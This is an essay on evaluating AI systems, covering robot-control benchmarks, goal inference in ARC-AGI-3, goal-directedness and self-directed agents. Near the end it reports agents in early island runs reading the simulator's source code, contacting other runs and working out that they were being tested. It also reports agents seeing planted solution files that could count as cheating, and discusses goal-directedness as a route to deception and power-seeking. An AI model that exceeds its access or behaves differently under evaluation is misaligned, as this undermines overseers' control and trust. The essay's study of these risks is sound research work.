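In robotics, a policy is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks fall into five categories. Some require precision, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes, and others require memory, such as putting objects into a basket in the order that another robot used.

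Developers can train their policies on 100 demonstrations of each of 34 tasks. The other eight tasks, in the "open" category, have no demonstrations, so a policy has to apply its skills to an unfamiliar goal. The policy attempts each task 50 times, and the simulator checks whether each attempt succeeded. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates in the five categories.

The highest success rate of any policy rose from 8.8% in early July 2026 to 14.9% in early August, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). By 10 September the leading policy, DM0.5, had reached 19.3%.

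Zhang and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-6 Astra, without training it on any of them. At each turn, Astra received images from three cameras and the positions of both arms. It output a new position for one or both hands, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. Astra had no ready-made commands for grasping or placing objects. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5 and human experts who controlled the simulated robot remotely.

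| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 79.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 76.0% |

Astra came first overall only because of the open category. Without it, DM0.5 would lead by about 24% to 20%. A test of general intelligence can reasonably emphasise unfamiliar tasks, but DM0.5 would probably be the better choice for a factory that repeats the same insertion all day.

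The comparison also favours Astra in one respect, because its prompt described each task and the stages that earn partial credit, and the specialised policies did not get this text. Astra could also think for as long as it needed between movements, because only movements counted towards the simulator's step limit. It still did poorly when objects moved by themselves, and in one episode it missed an object on a conveyor belt.

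Demonstrations didn't help Astra either. On a subset of 34 tasks, its success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with one given as images and hand positions, and 12.9% with one given in words. The 5-point drop could be due to chance, but the 10-point drop is probably too large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene.

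These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. DM0.5 scores 70.8 out of 100 on the first-season leaderboard of a newer benchmark, *RoboColiseum* (2026), but only 24.9 on RoboDojo, even with partial credit. The top policy listed on that leaderboard, Prime-0, scores 77.5. In its second season, *RoboColiseum* lists language-model agents and specialised policies in separate tables because they produce movements so differently.

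### Comparing policies on real robots

Real robots are harder to test fairly, because lighting, camera angles and the robots differ between laboratories. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing policies in pairs. Its evaluators worked at seven universities with the same model of robot arm, and could choose any scene and task.

An evaluator requests two policies from a central server and doesn't learn which ones they are. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs one policy, then puts everything back as it was and runs the other. Each policy gets a progress score from 0 to 100, and the evaluator records which one did better and why.

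The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Two equally strong policies each win half the time, while a policy with a strength score 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty, since a task that both policies fail gives little evidence of which is stronger. Their ranking of seven policies, based on 612 comparisons, was closer to the ranking from exhaustive testing than the ranking from a conventional single-site test was.

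RoboArena's ranking covered 15 policies by October 2026, according to *AnyRank* (2026). Teams also had reason to manipulate it by then. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered as evaluators but often didn't finish the comparisons assigned to them. RoboArena now marks policies that have had few trials.

The main drawback for a scorecard is that the ranking is relative, so the top policy could still be much worse than a person. Testers could fix this by including in the ranking a human who controls the same arm remotely, without telling the evaluators.

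RoboDojo's real-robot tests do have a human comparison. They use 18 fixed tasks on three models of robot, with ten trials per task. A tester lines up the objects with a stored image before each trial, and three people who don't know which policy they are watching score the video. In July 2026, the best of ten policies, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 12.8% of trials. Human experts operating the robots by remote control succeeded every time.

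GPT-6 Astra has no official score on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing it because it repeatedly made unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the hardware, but nobody was hurt.

#### Ten trials are not many

On one of the real robots, a policy called InternVLA-A1 stacked bowls in seven trials out of ten, and π0.5 did so in six. The 95% Wilson intervals for their success rates are about 40% to 89% and 31% to 83%, respectively, so these results don't establish which policy is better at the task. A tester would need roughly 350 trials of each policy to reliably detect a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%.

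Few laboratories can run that many trials for every task. *AnyRank* proposes sequential testing, in which the tester checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence for a ranking is strong enough. This saves trials when one policy is clearly better. It saves few when two policies are nearly equal, but then their order matters less.

#### Body, task and training

π0.5 succeeded 21.7% of the time on one model of robot and 3.3% on another. The robots' bodies may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed, and Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of the policy for each robot. To isolate the effect of the body, they would have had to use the same tasks on all three robots. A score like 12.8% therefore applies to a particular combination of policy, training, robot and tasks.

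#### Whether simulated results carry over

If simulators predicted real performance, testers could run thousands of trials cheaply. NVIDIA reports that policies' rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with their real-world rankings on RoboArena. *AnyRank*, however, compared seven RoboArena policies' real results with their results in a world model, which predicts the video that a robot's movements would produce. The overall correlation was high, but mostly because one policy did badly in both settings. The world model did not predict the order of the other six well.

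RoboDojo's results show a similar pattern. Across the ten policies tested both in simulation and on real robots, the rank correlation between simulated and real success is about 0.63, but it falls to about 0.27 without the two weakest policies. InternVLA-A1 came eighth of the ten in simulation and second on real robots. The simulated and real tasks differ, and most of the real scores are close to zero, so this is not a clean test of the simulator. Still, a developer who chose a policy for a real robot by its simulated ranking could easily pick the wrong one.

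### What small changes did to LIBERO scores

By 2025, many policies succeeded on more than 90% of LIBERO's tasks. Two groups then tested policies on altered versions of these tasks, and scores fell sharply. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of two well-known policies.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
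| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with new wording, but largely because it has learned to ignore the instruction. Fei and colleagues also tried leaving the instruction blank, and the policy did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they changed the instruction from fetching the alphabet soup to fetching the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero because the policy tended to go for the original object.

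The policies did use their cameras. With every image blacked out, success collapsed to nearly zero, as it should in a valid ablation test.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. When they instead replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still fetched the bottle. A policy that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks failed when one instruction combined them.

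Zhou and colleagues blame the benchmark as well as the policies. LIBERO's test tasks match its training tasks except for tiny shifts in where objects start. A policy that repeats a memorised movement can therefore score highly, much as a simple classifier could on CLADDER. Random-letter instructions are a less convincing test than moved objects, because a policy that can't ask for clarification may as well do the usual task. The collapse was also incomplete, since π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with objects moved, while the other two policies scored zero.

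#### Later results

Newer policies do better on the changed tasks, but their scores are hard to compare. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports 73.1% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on the original tasks and 82.7% after training on changed ones too. The higher figure is weaker evidence of flexibility, because the policy had trained on the same kinds of change. Both figures may also be slightly too high, since each is the best of several evaluations during training.

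In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 98.2% on the original tasks and 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose, the change that had hurt the earlier policies most. Changes of viewpoint remained a problem. In the same month, *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presented a method that raised success under camera changes from 80.2% to 88.4%, but success from a new starting pose remained at about 37%. Improving on one kind of change evidently doesn't guarantee improvement on another, so a single LIBERO-Plus total can hide a serious weakness.

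According to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), the benchmark's official procedure adds a label such as "table 1" to the instruction when something other than the wording has changed. This label could lower the score of a policy that attends closely to language, but it would not affect one that ignores language.

Language models that write control programs may have an advantage when instructions are reworded. One such system, CaP-Agent0, matched π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO when objects were moved and did much better than π0.5 when instructions were rephrased, according to its developers in The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

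Zhang and colleagues also ran small perturbation tests on GPT-6 Astra, using a RoboDojo task that required picking up an object. Astra succeeded in all eight scenes with its camera images upside down, in six with them mirrored, and in three when the software shifted every movement by about 10 centimetres in a random direction. They chose scenes that Astra had already solved, so it might have failed some of them on a second attempt even without the changes. Its success with upside-down images is harder to explain by memorised movements.

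### What to compare a robot with

People and robots are hard to test in the same way because they have different bodies. If people used their own hands, the results would reflect every difference between a person and a robot, including touch and the number of fingers. That comparison is useful to an employer who wants to know whether a robot can do a job, but less useful as a measure of intelligence because a robot could score lower for having poor hardware.

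Remote control solves much of this problem by giving the person and the policy the same robot. In RoboDojo's simulator, human experts used virtual reality equipment under the same time limits as the policies and succeeded 64% of the time on precision tasks. Most people could probably insert tubes more reliably by hand, so a policy that reached 64% would match an expert using this equipment, not human dexterity in general. Remote control also works for robots with nonhuman bodies, such as drones, which people can learn to fly.

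Burnell and colleagues want human baselines to come from a representative sample of adults, but RoboDojo's comes from three people who had each practised controlling simulated robots for more than 1,000 hours and had helped create the training data. Ordinary adults would score lower at first, which would make the policies look better. No amount of practice is obviously right, so testers should at least report how much practice participants had, and ideally how their scores changed as they practised.

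Success rates also leave out speed. A robot that takes five minutes to pick up a cup gets the same credit as a person who takes two seconds, if both finish within the time limit. Completion times should include the time a system spends thinking, because objects in a real kitchen keep moving while it thinks.

### Whether computer skills can stand in for physical ones

Burnell and colleagues list computer control next to motor control. Tests of computer use are much cheaper than tests with robots, so it would be convenient if they could also measure motor control.

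Computer skills carry over when a robot comes with good software. In the second phase of its Project Fetch, Anthropic found that its latest Claude models could do much of the work of operating a robot dog. They still had trouble using it to move a beach ball precisely, and none of the tasks required them to develop the low-level control that moves the robot's joints. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, which followed further work with a drone, describes models as on track to use off-the-shelf robots nearly as easily as coding agents use software tools. That prediction covers robots that can already walk or fly, but not tasks like opening a jar, where the difficulty lies in the contact between the hand and the object.

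Computer skills can be a poor predictor of how well a model controls a robot directly. GPT-5.5 scored high on Epoch AI's index but succeeded in only 0.88% of RoboDojo trials, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% with the same cameras and commands. Astra's result came less than five months after GPT-5.5's release, a jump like the one on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Even Astra succeeded on only 4% of the precision tasks, so testers who want to know whether a system can control a robot still have to test it on a robot.

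## Measuring how a system pursues and sets its own goals

A good research assistant finishes an assigned experiment without getting sidetracked. A better one can also work out what a vague supervisor wants, and a few can find a question of their own worth studying. A person or an AI system may have one of these abilities without the others. Burnell and colleagues' list covers all three in a single entry, "goal setting and maintenance".

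Keeping to an assigned goal is the easiest of these to test, because the tester tells the system what counts as success. When the goal is unstated, the tester still has a standard for success but doesn't share it with the system. Choosing a goal is much harder to score. Suppose a tester leaves a system in a workshop and gives it a point for each chair it makes. If the tester announces this rule, making chairs becomes an assigned goal and the system no longer has a goal to choose. If the tester keeps the rule secret, a system that chooses to make an excellent violin instead gets no points.

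### Keeping to an assigned goal

A system that does badly at an assigned task may lack the skills, or it may have them and not use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

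$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{possible}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here R_actual is the system's average result and R_random is the average result of choosing actions at random. R_possible is the average result the system would get if it made full use of its skills. A score of 1 means the system made full use of its skills, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

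One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The system can choose from up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and can measure them as often as it likes. Each measurement is typically off by about 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. With five blocks, picking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and perfect measurement gives 17.5 cm. Here are two imaginary systems:

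| System | Average height its measuring skill allows | Average height it builds | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 cm | 16 cm | 0.5 |
| B | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |

Their towers are equally tall, but A could have done better and B could not.

To estimate R_possible, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes the simulator replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

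All eight models, tested in spring 2025, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their skills.

The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a lasting trait. That trait may not be willingness to make an effort, because coordinating several subtasks is itself a skill, and a model without it would score below 1 however hard it tried. Everitt and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that the models' logs nearly always contained a sensible plan and that longer context did not explain the drop in performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers,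 and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Effort seems to explain some of the gap, but encouragement did not close it.

Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and measured the same block over and over. Counting how long a system persists would be simpler, but it can mislead because it would treat such loops as dedication.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, navigate grid mazes to a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. Keys are usually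 useful in games, so a habit from training may have competed with the assigned goal.

They also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map that included the model's own position and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. A wrong turn may therefore come from a mistaken belief about where the goal is, but a tester who saw only the moves could take it for a lack of commitment. However, this method requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outside testers.

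### Working out an unstated goal

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games are not told the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as turn-based puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and has to experiment to learn what these controls do and what ends a level. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols that would reveal these rules.

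Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, which random play sometimes solves. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, and the designers ran up to a million random moves to check that luck would not solve them. People can solve all the games, partly because the foundation kept only those that passed its tests with human players.

The foundation lists "goal-setting" as one of four abilities the games test, along with exploration, modelling and planning. Its earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), used the term "goal acquisition", which fits better because the games' designers set the goals.

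#### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the score for level l as

$$S_l = \min\left\{\frac{h^2}{a^2},\ 1.15\right\}$$

where h is the human action count and a is the system's. A system that takes twice as many actions as people do gets a quarter of the credit. For a game with n levels, of which the system finishes the first k, the total is

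$$E = \frac{\min\left(\sum_{l=1}^{k} l,\ \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

Level 6 therefore counts six times as much as level 1. If people need 20 actions for each level of a six-level game, and a system finishes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 40 actions, its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 out of a possible 21, so the system scores about 11% after finishing half the levels.

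Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves. A low score is hard to interpret. In principle, a system that finished every level with 15 times as many actions as people would score about 0.4%, close to GPT-5.5's result in April 2026. Another system could get the same score by finishing one or two early levels and never working out what the rest required. Reporting the share of levels finished alongside the score would distinguish these cases.

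#### Scores since launch

*Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. Scores on different sets are not strictly comparable, but the trend is clear. The July 2025 preview score comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, preview games | StochasticGoose, a reinforcement learning system | 12.58% |
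| March 2026, launch | Leading AI systems | Below 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November 2026, hidden competition games | Banwait's Sarbloh, on one graphics processor without internet access | 16.53% |

Several systems built on frontier models now score between 95.5% and 100% on the public games, including one that uses GPT-5.5 and scores 99.99%. Developers can study these games and adapt their harnesses to them, so scores on hidden games are better evidence that a system can work out an unfamiliar goal.

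#### Seeing the game and finding the goal

Banwait argues that models have struggled mainly because they could not see the games properly. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to finish the first level of one game in 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as rows of numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture, and in six when it also received a description of the layout and could write code. People take about ten. This was a single trial of each format on one level, but a gap that large probably isn't just chance.

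A second comparison is less convincing. On a harder level, the model used all its actions on objects that did nothing, even though it had screenshots. When Banwait also told it what each object was for and how the game worked, it finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and had only misperceived the scene. But the briefing also included the rules, which the player is supposed to discover, so the model may have seen the objects correctly without knowing what to do with them.

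Sarbloh, Banwait's own system, separates facts about the grid from guesses about what objects are for. Ordinary code calculates the facts, such as which squares connect. The model receives the guesses labelled as guesses, each with a one-move test. On 23 games that Banwait had not used in development, the code read the grid perfectly. Guesses about purpose from a single frame were right only 6% to 50% of the time, so a player usually can't tell a game's goal by looking at it.

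To measure goal inference separately, a tester could give a system the same games with and without a sentence stating the winning condition. The difference in the number of actions would show how many more the system needs when it has to find the goal itself. ARC-AGI-3's official score doesn't include this comparison.

### Information that the agent wasn't looking for

An agent may also need to change its plan when something useful turns up. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, call the ability to notice and investigate such things environmental curiosity. They tested it in April 2026 by planting complete solutions in three existing benchmarks. In two, the solution was a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was a command that, according to its help text, returned the complete solution to the task.

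| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld, everyday apps | over 90% | at most 6% |

The ranges cover three models, and newer models have surpassed all three. In AppWorld, the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in 0.5%.

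Suspicion of a trap does not seem to explain why the agents did not use the solution. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they saw the solution but left it alone. This model found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, and the agents usually did not mention the solution in their reasoning. When the researchers put the solution directly into the prompt, agents used it and solved far more tasks, so they could understand it.

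On Terminal-Bench, the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b used the solution rose from 11% with little reasoning to 37% with a lot. On SWE-Bench, adding a specialised file editor improved the agents' overall results but made them less likely to open a solution they had seen. The researchers suspect that agents with such a tool start editing straight away instead of looking around first.

Whether opening the file is desirable depends on the setting. A programmer should use a bug fix that a colleague has already written, but a student who finds the answer key during an exam should not use it. Another evaluator might therefore call opening the file cheating. A test of curiosity would be easier to interpret if the planted information were plainly legitimate to use, such as a colleague's note about how a program works.

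### Agents that choose their own goals

Researchers can study exploration without assigning a task. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) put models in three text-based worlds, told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps, and recorded what percentage of the places, objects and possible actions on a checklist they found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average and the small open model Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. Qwen3-4B found 18.8% after training that rewarded only finished tasks.

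The agents did not see the checklist, but the researchers had decided what was worth finding. Ye and colleagues also used a measure that depends less on that choice. They gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, which then attempted tasks in those worlds. Claude's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 points on average, while Qwen3-4B's notes lowered it by 2.2.

An autotelic agent goes further and generates its own goals as well as pursuing them. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Such an agent needs some way to decide which goals to work on, and one candidate is learning progress, the change in its success rate at a goal over time. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed the idea for robots in 2007. Here is how it might guide a robot that plays with blocks:

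| Possible goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack 2 blocks | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Stack 5 blocks | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Stack 50 blocks | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The robot would practise stacking five blocks, because it has already mastered two and is making no progress with fifty. Once it could reliably stack five, its progress would slow and it would move to another task. An agent that only sought surprises might instead watch television static all day, because it could never learn to predict the static.

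Learning progress doesn't measure whether a goal is worthwhile. Someone memorising a telephone directory, for example, makes steady progress for years. The designer also chose learning progress as the signal, so the agent picks its own goals by a standard it didn't set.

#### Definitions of open-endedness

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) call an environment open-ended if it has no fixed end state, time limit or final objective. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

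Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The products are novel if, for an observer who stops watching at t, there is always a later product that is harder to predict:

$$\text{for every } T > t \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell(t, T') > \ell(t, T)$$

They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes a given product easier to predict:

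$$\ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

A clock fails the novelty test because its behaviour next year is as predictable as its behaviour tomorrow. Watching television static for an hour doesn't help anyone predict the next frame, so static fails the learnability test. A composer could pass both tests if the late works would confuse someone who knew only the early ones but make sense to someone who had followed the whole career.

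This gives a tester something to calculate without naming a goal in advance. But the result depends on the observer, since a chess master and a beginner would find different games predictable. No finite test can show that novelty will continue forever, and novel, learnable products can still be useless.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The most detailed study of what an AI agent does without a task is *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). In the study, the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, controlled a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, named Eko, received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects.

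They ran 13 copies for 30 hours each. Every hour, they cleared the agent's conversation and restored the island, but the agent kept its own files, one for events and another for knowledge and techniques. Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to "just continue doing whatever you want to do".

The agents built towers, climbed, drew pictures with the cubes, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They started from the same state but went on to do different things. Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out a different figure on the ground every hour, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Agent 10 celebrated juggling two blocks for 50 cycles, then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than one throw takes to land. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

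Some agents ran experiments. Agent 9 found that a block flew much higher if it threw the block while jumping, and proposed that the block inherited the agent's speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should fall short, and it did when the agent tried this. Cloos and colleagues had not known about this effect, which an AI coding assistant had added when it wrote the simulator's code.

#### Tests against inexperienced copies

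To avoid scoring the agents' goals, the researchers scored what the agents had learned. They gave each experienced agent four tasks it had not known about, with an hour for each, and compared it with copies whose memory files were blank. Both used the same underlying model, so any lasting difference had to come from the files.

| Task | 13 agents with 30 hours' experience | 13 agents without experience |
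|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the island's highest point, the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar results | Similar results |

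The island's twelve cubes can make only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent must discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The other results make chance a less likely explanation for the overall advantage.

#### Removing one piece of knowledge

Cloos and colleagues then edited the memories of three agents, and ran each agent five times on every task with and without the edit. When they deleted every mention of the rock technique from Agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, with no clear change on the other tasks. Without its notes on throwing while jumping, Agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it placed more objects on the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them, which was slower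 but more reliable.

Memory could also do harm. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The note was false, and deleting it made the agent's towers taller. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a platform.

The edits are strong evidence that particular notes caused particular results, because little else differed between the two versions. But the edits involve only three agents, which the researchers selected, so they don't show how often a typical note helps or harms.

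#### What the experiment leaves open

The instructions assigned no task but encouraged exploration, and a file on the agent's character described it as naturally curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the character description is unlikely to have produced the behaviour. These agents still had other encouragement, since the automatic message discouraged them from stopping and the memory template suggested recording hypotheses and what would confirm them.

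The researchers drew up a fixed list of activities after watching recordings, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it to label what the agents did. An activity outside the list could only be labelled "other", so the count of activities can underestimate variety. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 showed a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. If the list was based mainly on what Claude agents did, it would exaggerate that difference. It would not explain all of it, because the GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing files.

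Claude Opus 5 also judged whether the behaviour was play, rating episodes for self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe and loosely held goals. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5. The judge was not given the models' names and was instructed not to count talk without action. But each model's score is the sum over all its episodes, so an agent with more episodes scores higher even if each one is no more playful. Ratings from people who watched the replays without the agents' commentary would be a more independent check.

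The study's biggest gap is that it compared these agents with inexperienced ones that had spent no time on the island. The tests therefore show that 30 hours of experience helped, but not that the agents benefited from choosing their own goals. Agents that had spent 30 hours on randomly assigned tasks might have done just as well or better. The study needs such a group to show that the agents chose good goals.

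The choice of final tasks matters too. Three of the four involved towers or putting things on the Spire by hand, and none involved drawing. Agent 12 may have become very good at laying out figures, but like the violin maker in the workshop, it would have received no credit for that skill.

#### A smaller model that set its own tasks

Nachkov and colleagues got much less variety in October 2025. They let Qwen3-4B read and write files, and told it to propose a task and then solve it. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and several programs that check for square numbers. These are standard beginner exercises and are probably common in its training data.

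The agent explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. If it did not record that it had finished a task, it tended to propose the same one again. Recording the task, the action and the outcome together led to more varied tasks, so the repetition came partly from gaps in its memory rather than an inability to think of new tasks.

The differences between Eko and Nachkov's agent, and between Opus and Haiku on the island, fit the idea that stronger models choose more varied goals. But Eko also had a physical world to explore and a far more elaborate memory, while Nachkov's agent had a folder of files. Running Qwen3-4B on the island would show how much of the difference comes from the model. Eko's goals were not especially original either, since basketball and butterflies are as familiar from training data as calculators. However, what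 the agents learned about the island was new.

### Whether to score self-direction

Choosing goals involves both a capability and a propensity, and the island experiment mixes the two. The GPT-5.5 agents rested more, which is evidence of what they tend to do without a task, but little evidence of how well they would choose goals if required to.

A researcher could test goal setting by giving copies of each system ten hours to prepare for unknown tasks in a new environment. Some copies would choose their own practice goals, and others would get goals picked at random or by an experienced person. If the copies that chose for themselves did better on the final tasks than those with random goals, they would have shown some skill at choosing what to learn. The test wouldn't cover every kind of goal choice. Choosing a research question, for example, also takes judgement about what matters, and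 people would have to rate the questions or wait to see what came of them.

The propensity is harder to put on a scorecard, because more of it is not always better. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require an agent to show restraint in pursuing a goal, such as not committing fraud to make money. They describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems that use unethical or unsafe means, such as deceiving people or acquiring power, to reach a long-term goal. Publishing a measure could increase this risk, since developers could train their models to score higher on it.

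They reply that a clear picture of the risk outweighs the added danger, especially as developers already have plenty of reasons to make models more goal-directed. This is a good argument for measuring the propensity but a much weaker one for awarding points for it, because a total that rises with self-direction gives developers another reason to increase it. A scorecard could report the propensity without adding it to the total, much as Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale.

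Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken human oversight. They want agents to play only in places built for it, with extra monitoring and containment. In their early runs, before they isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some agents read the island's source code, and some found other runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out that they were part of an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing.

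The researchers want an agent that explores freely when the setting allows it and otherwise strictly follows instructions. A tester could check this on the island by interrupting an agent during a project it had chosen, telling it to stop or do something dull, and recording whether it complied.
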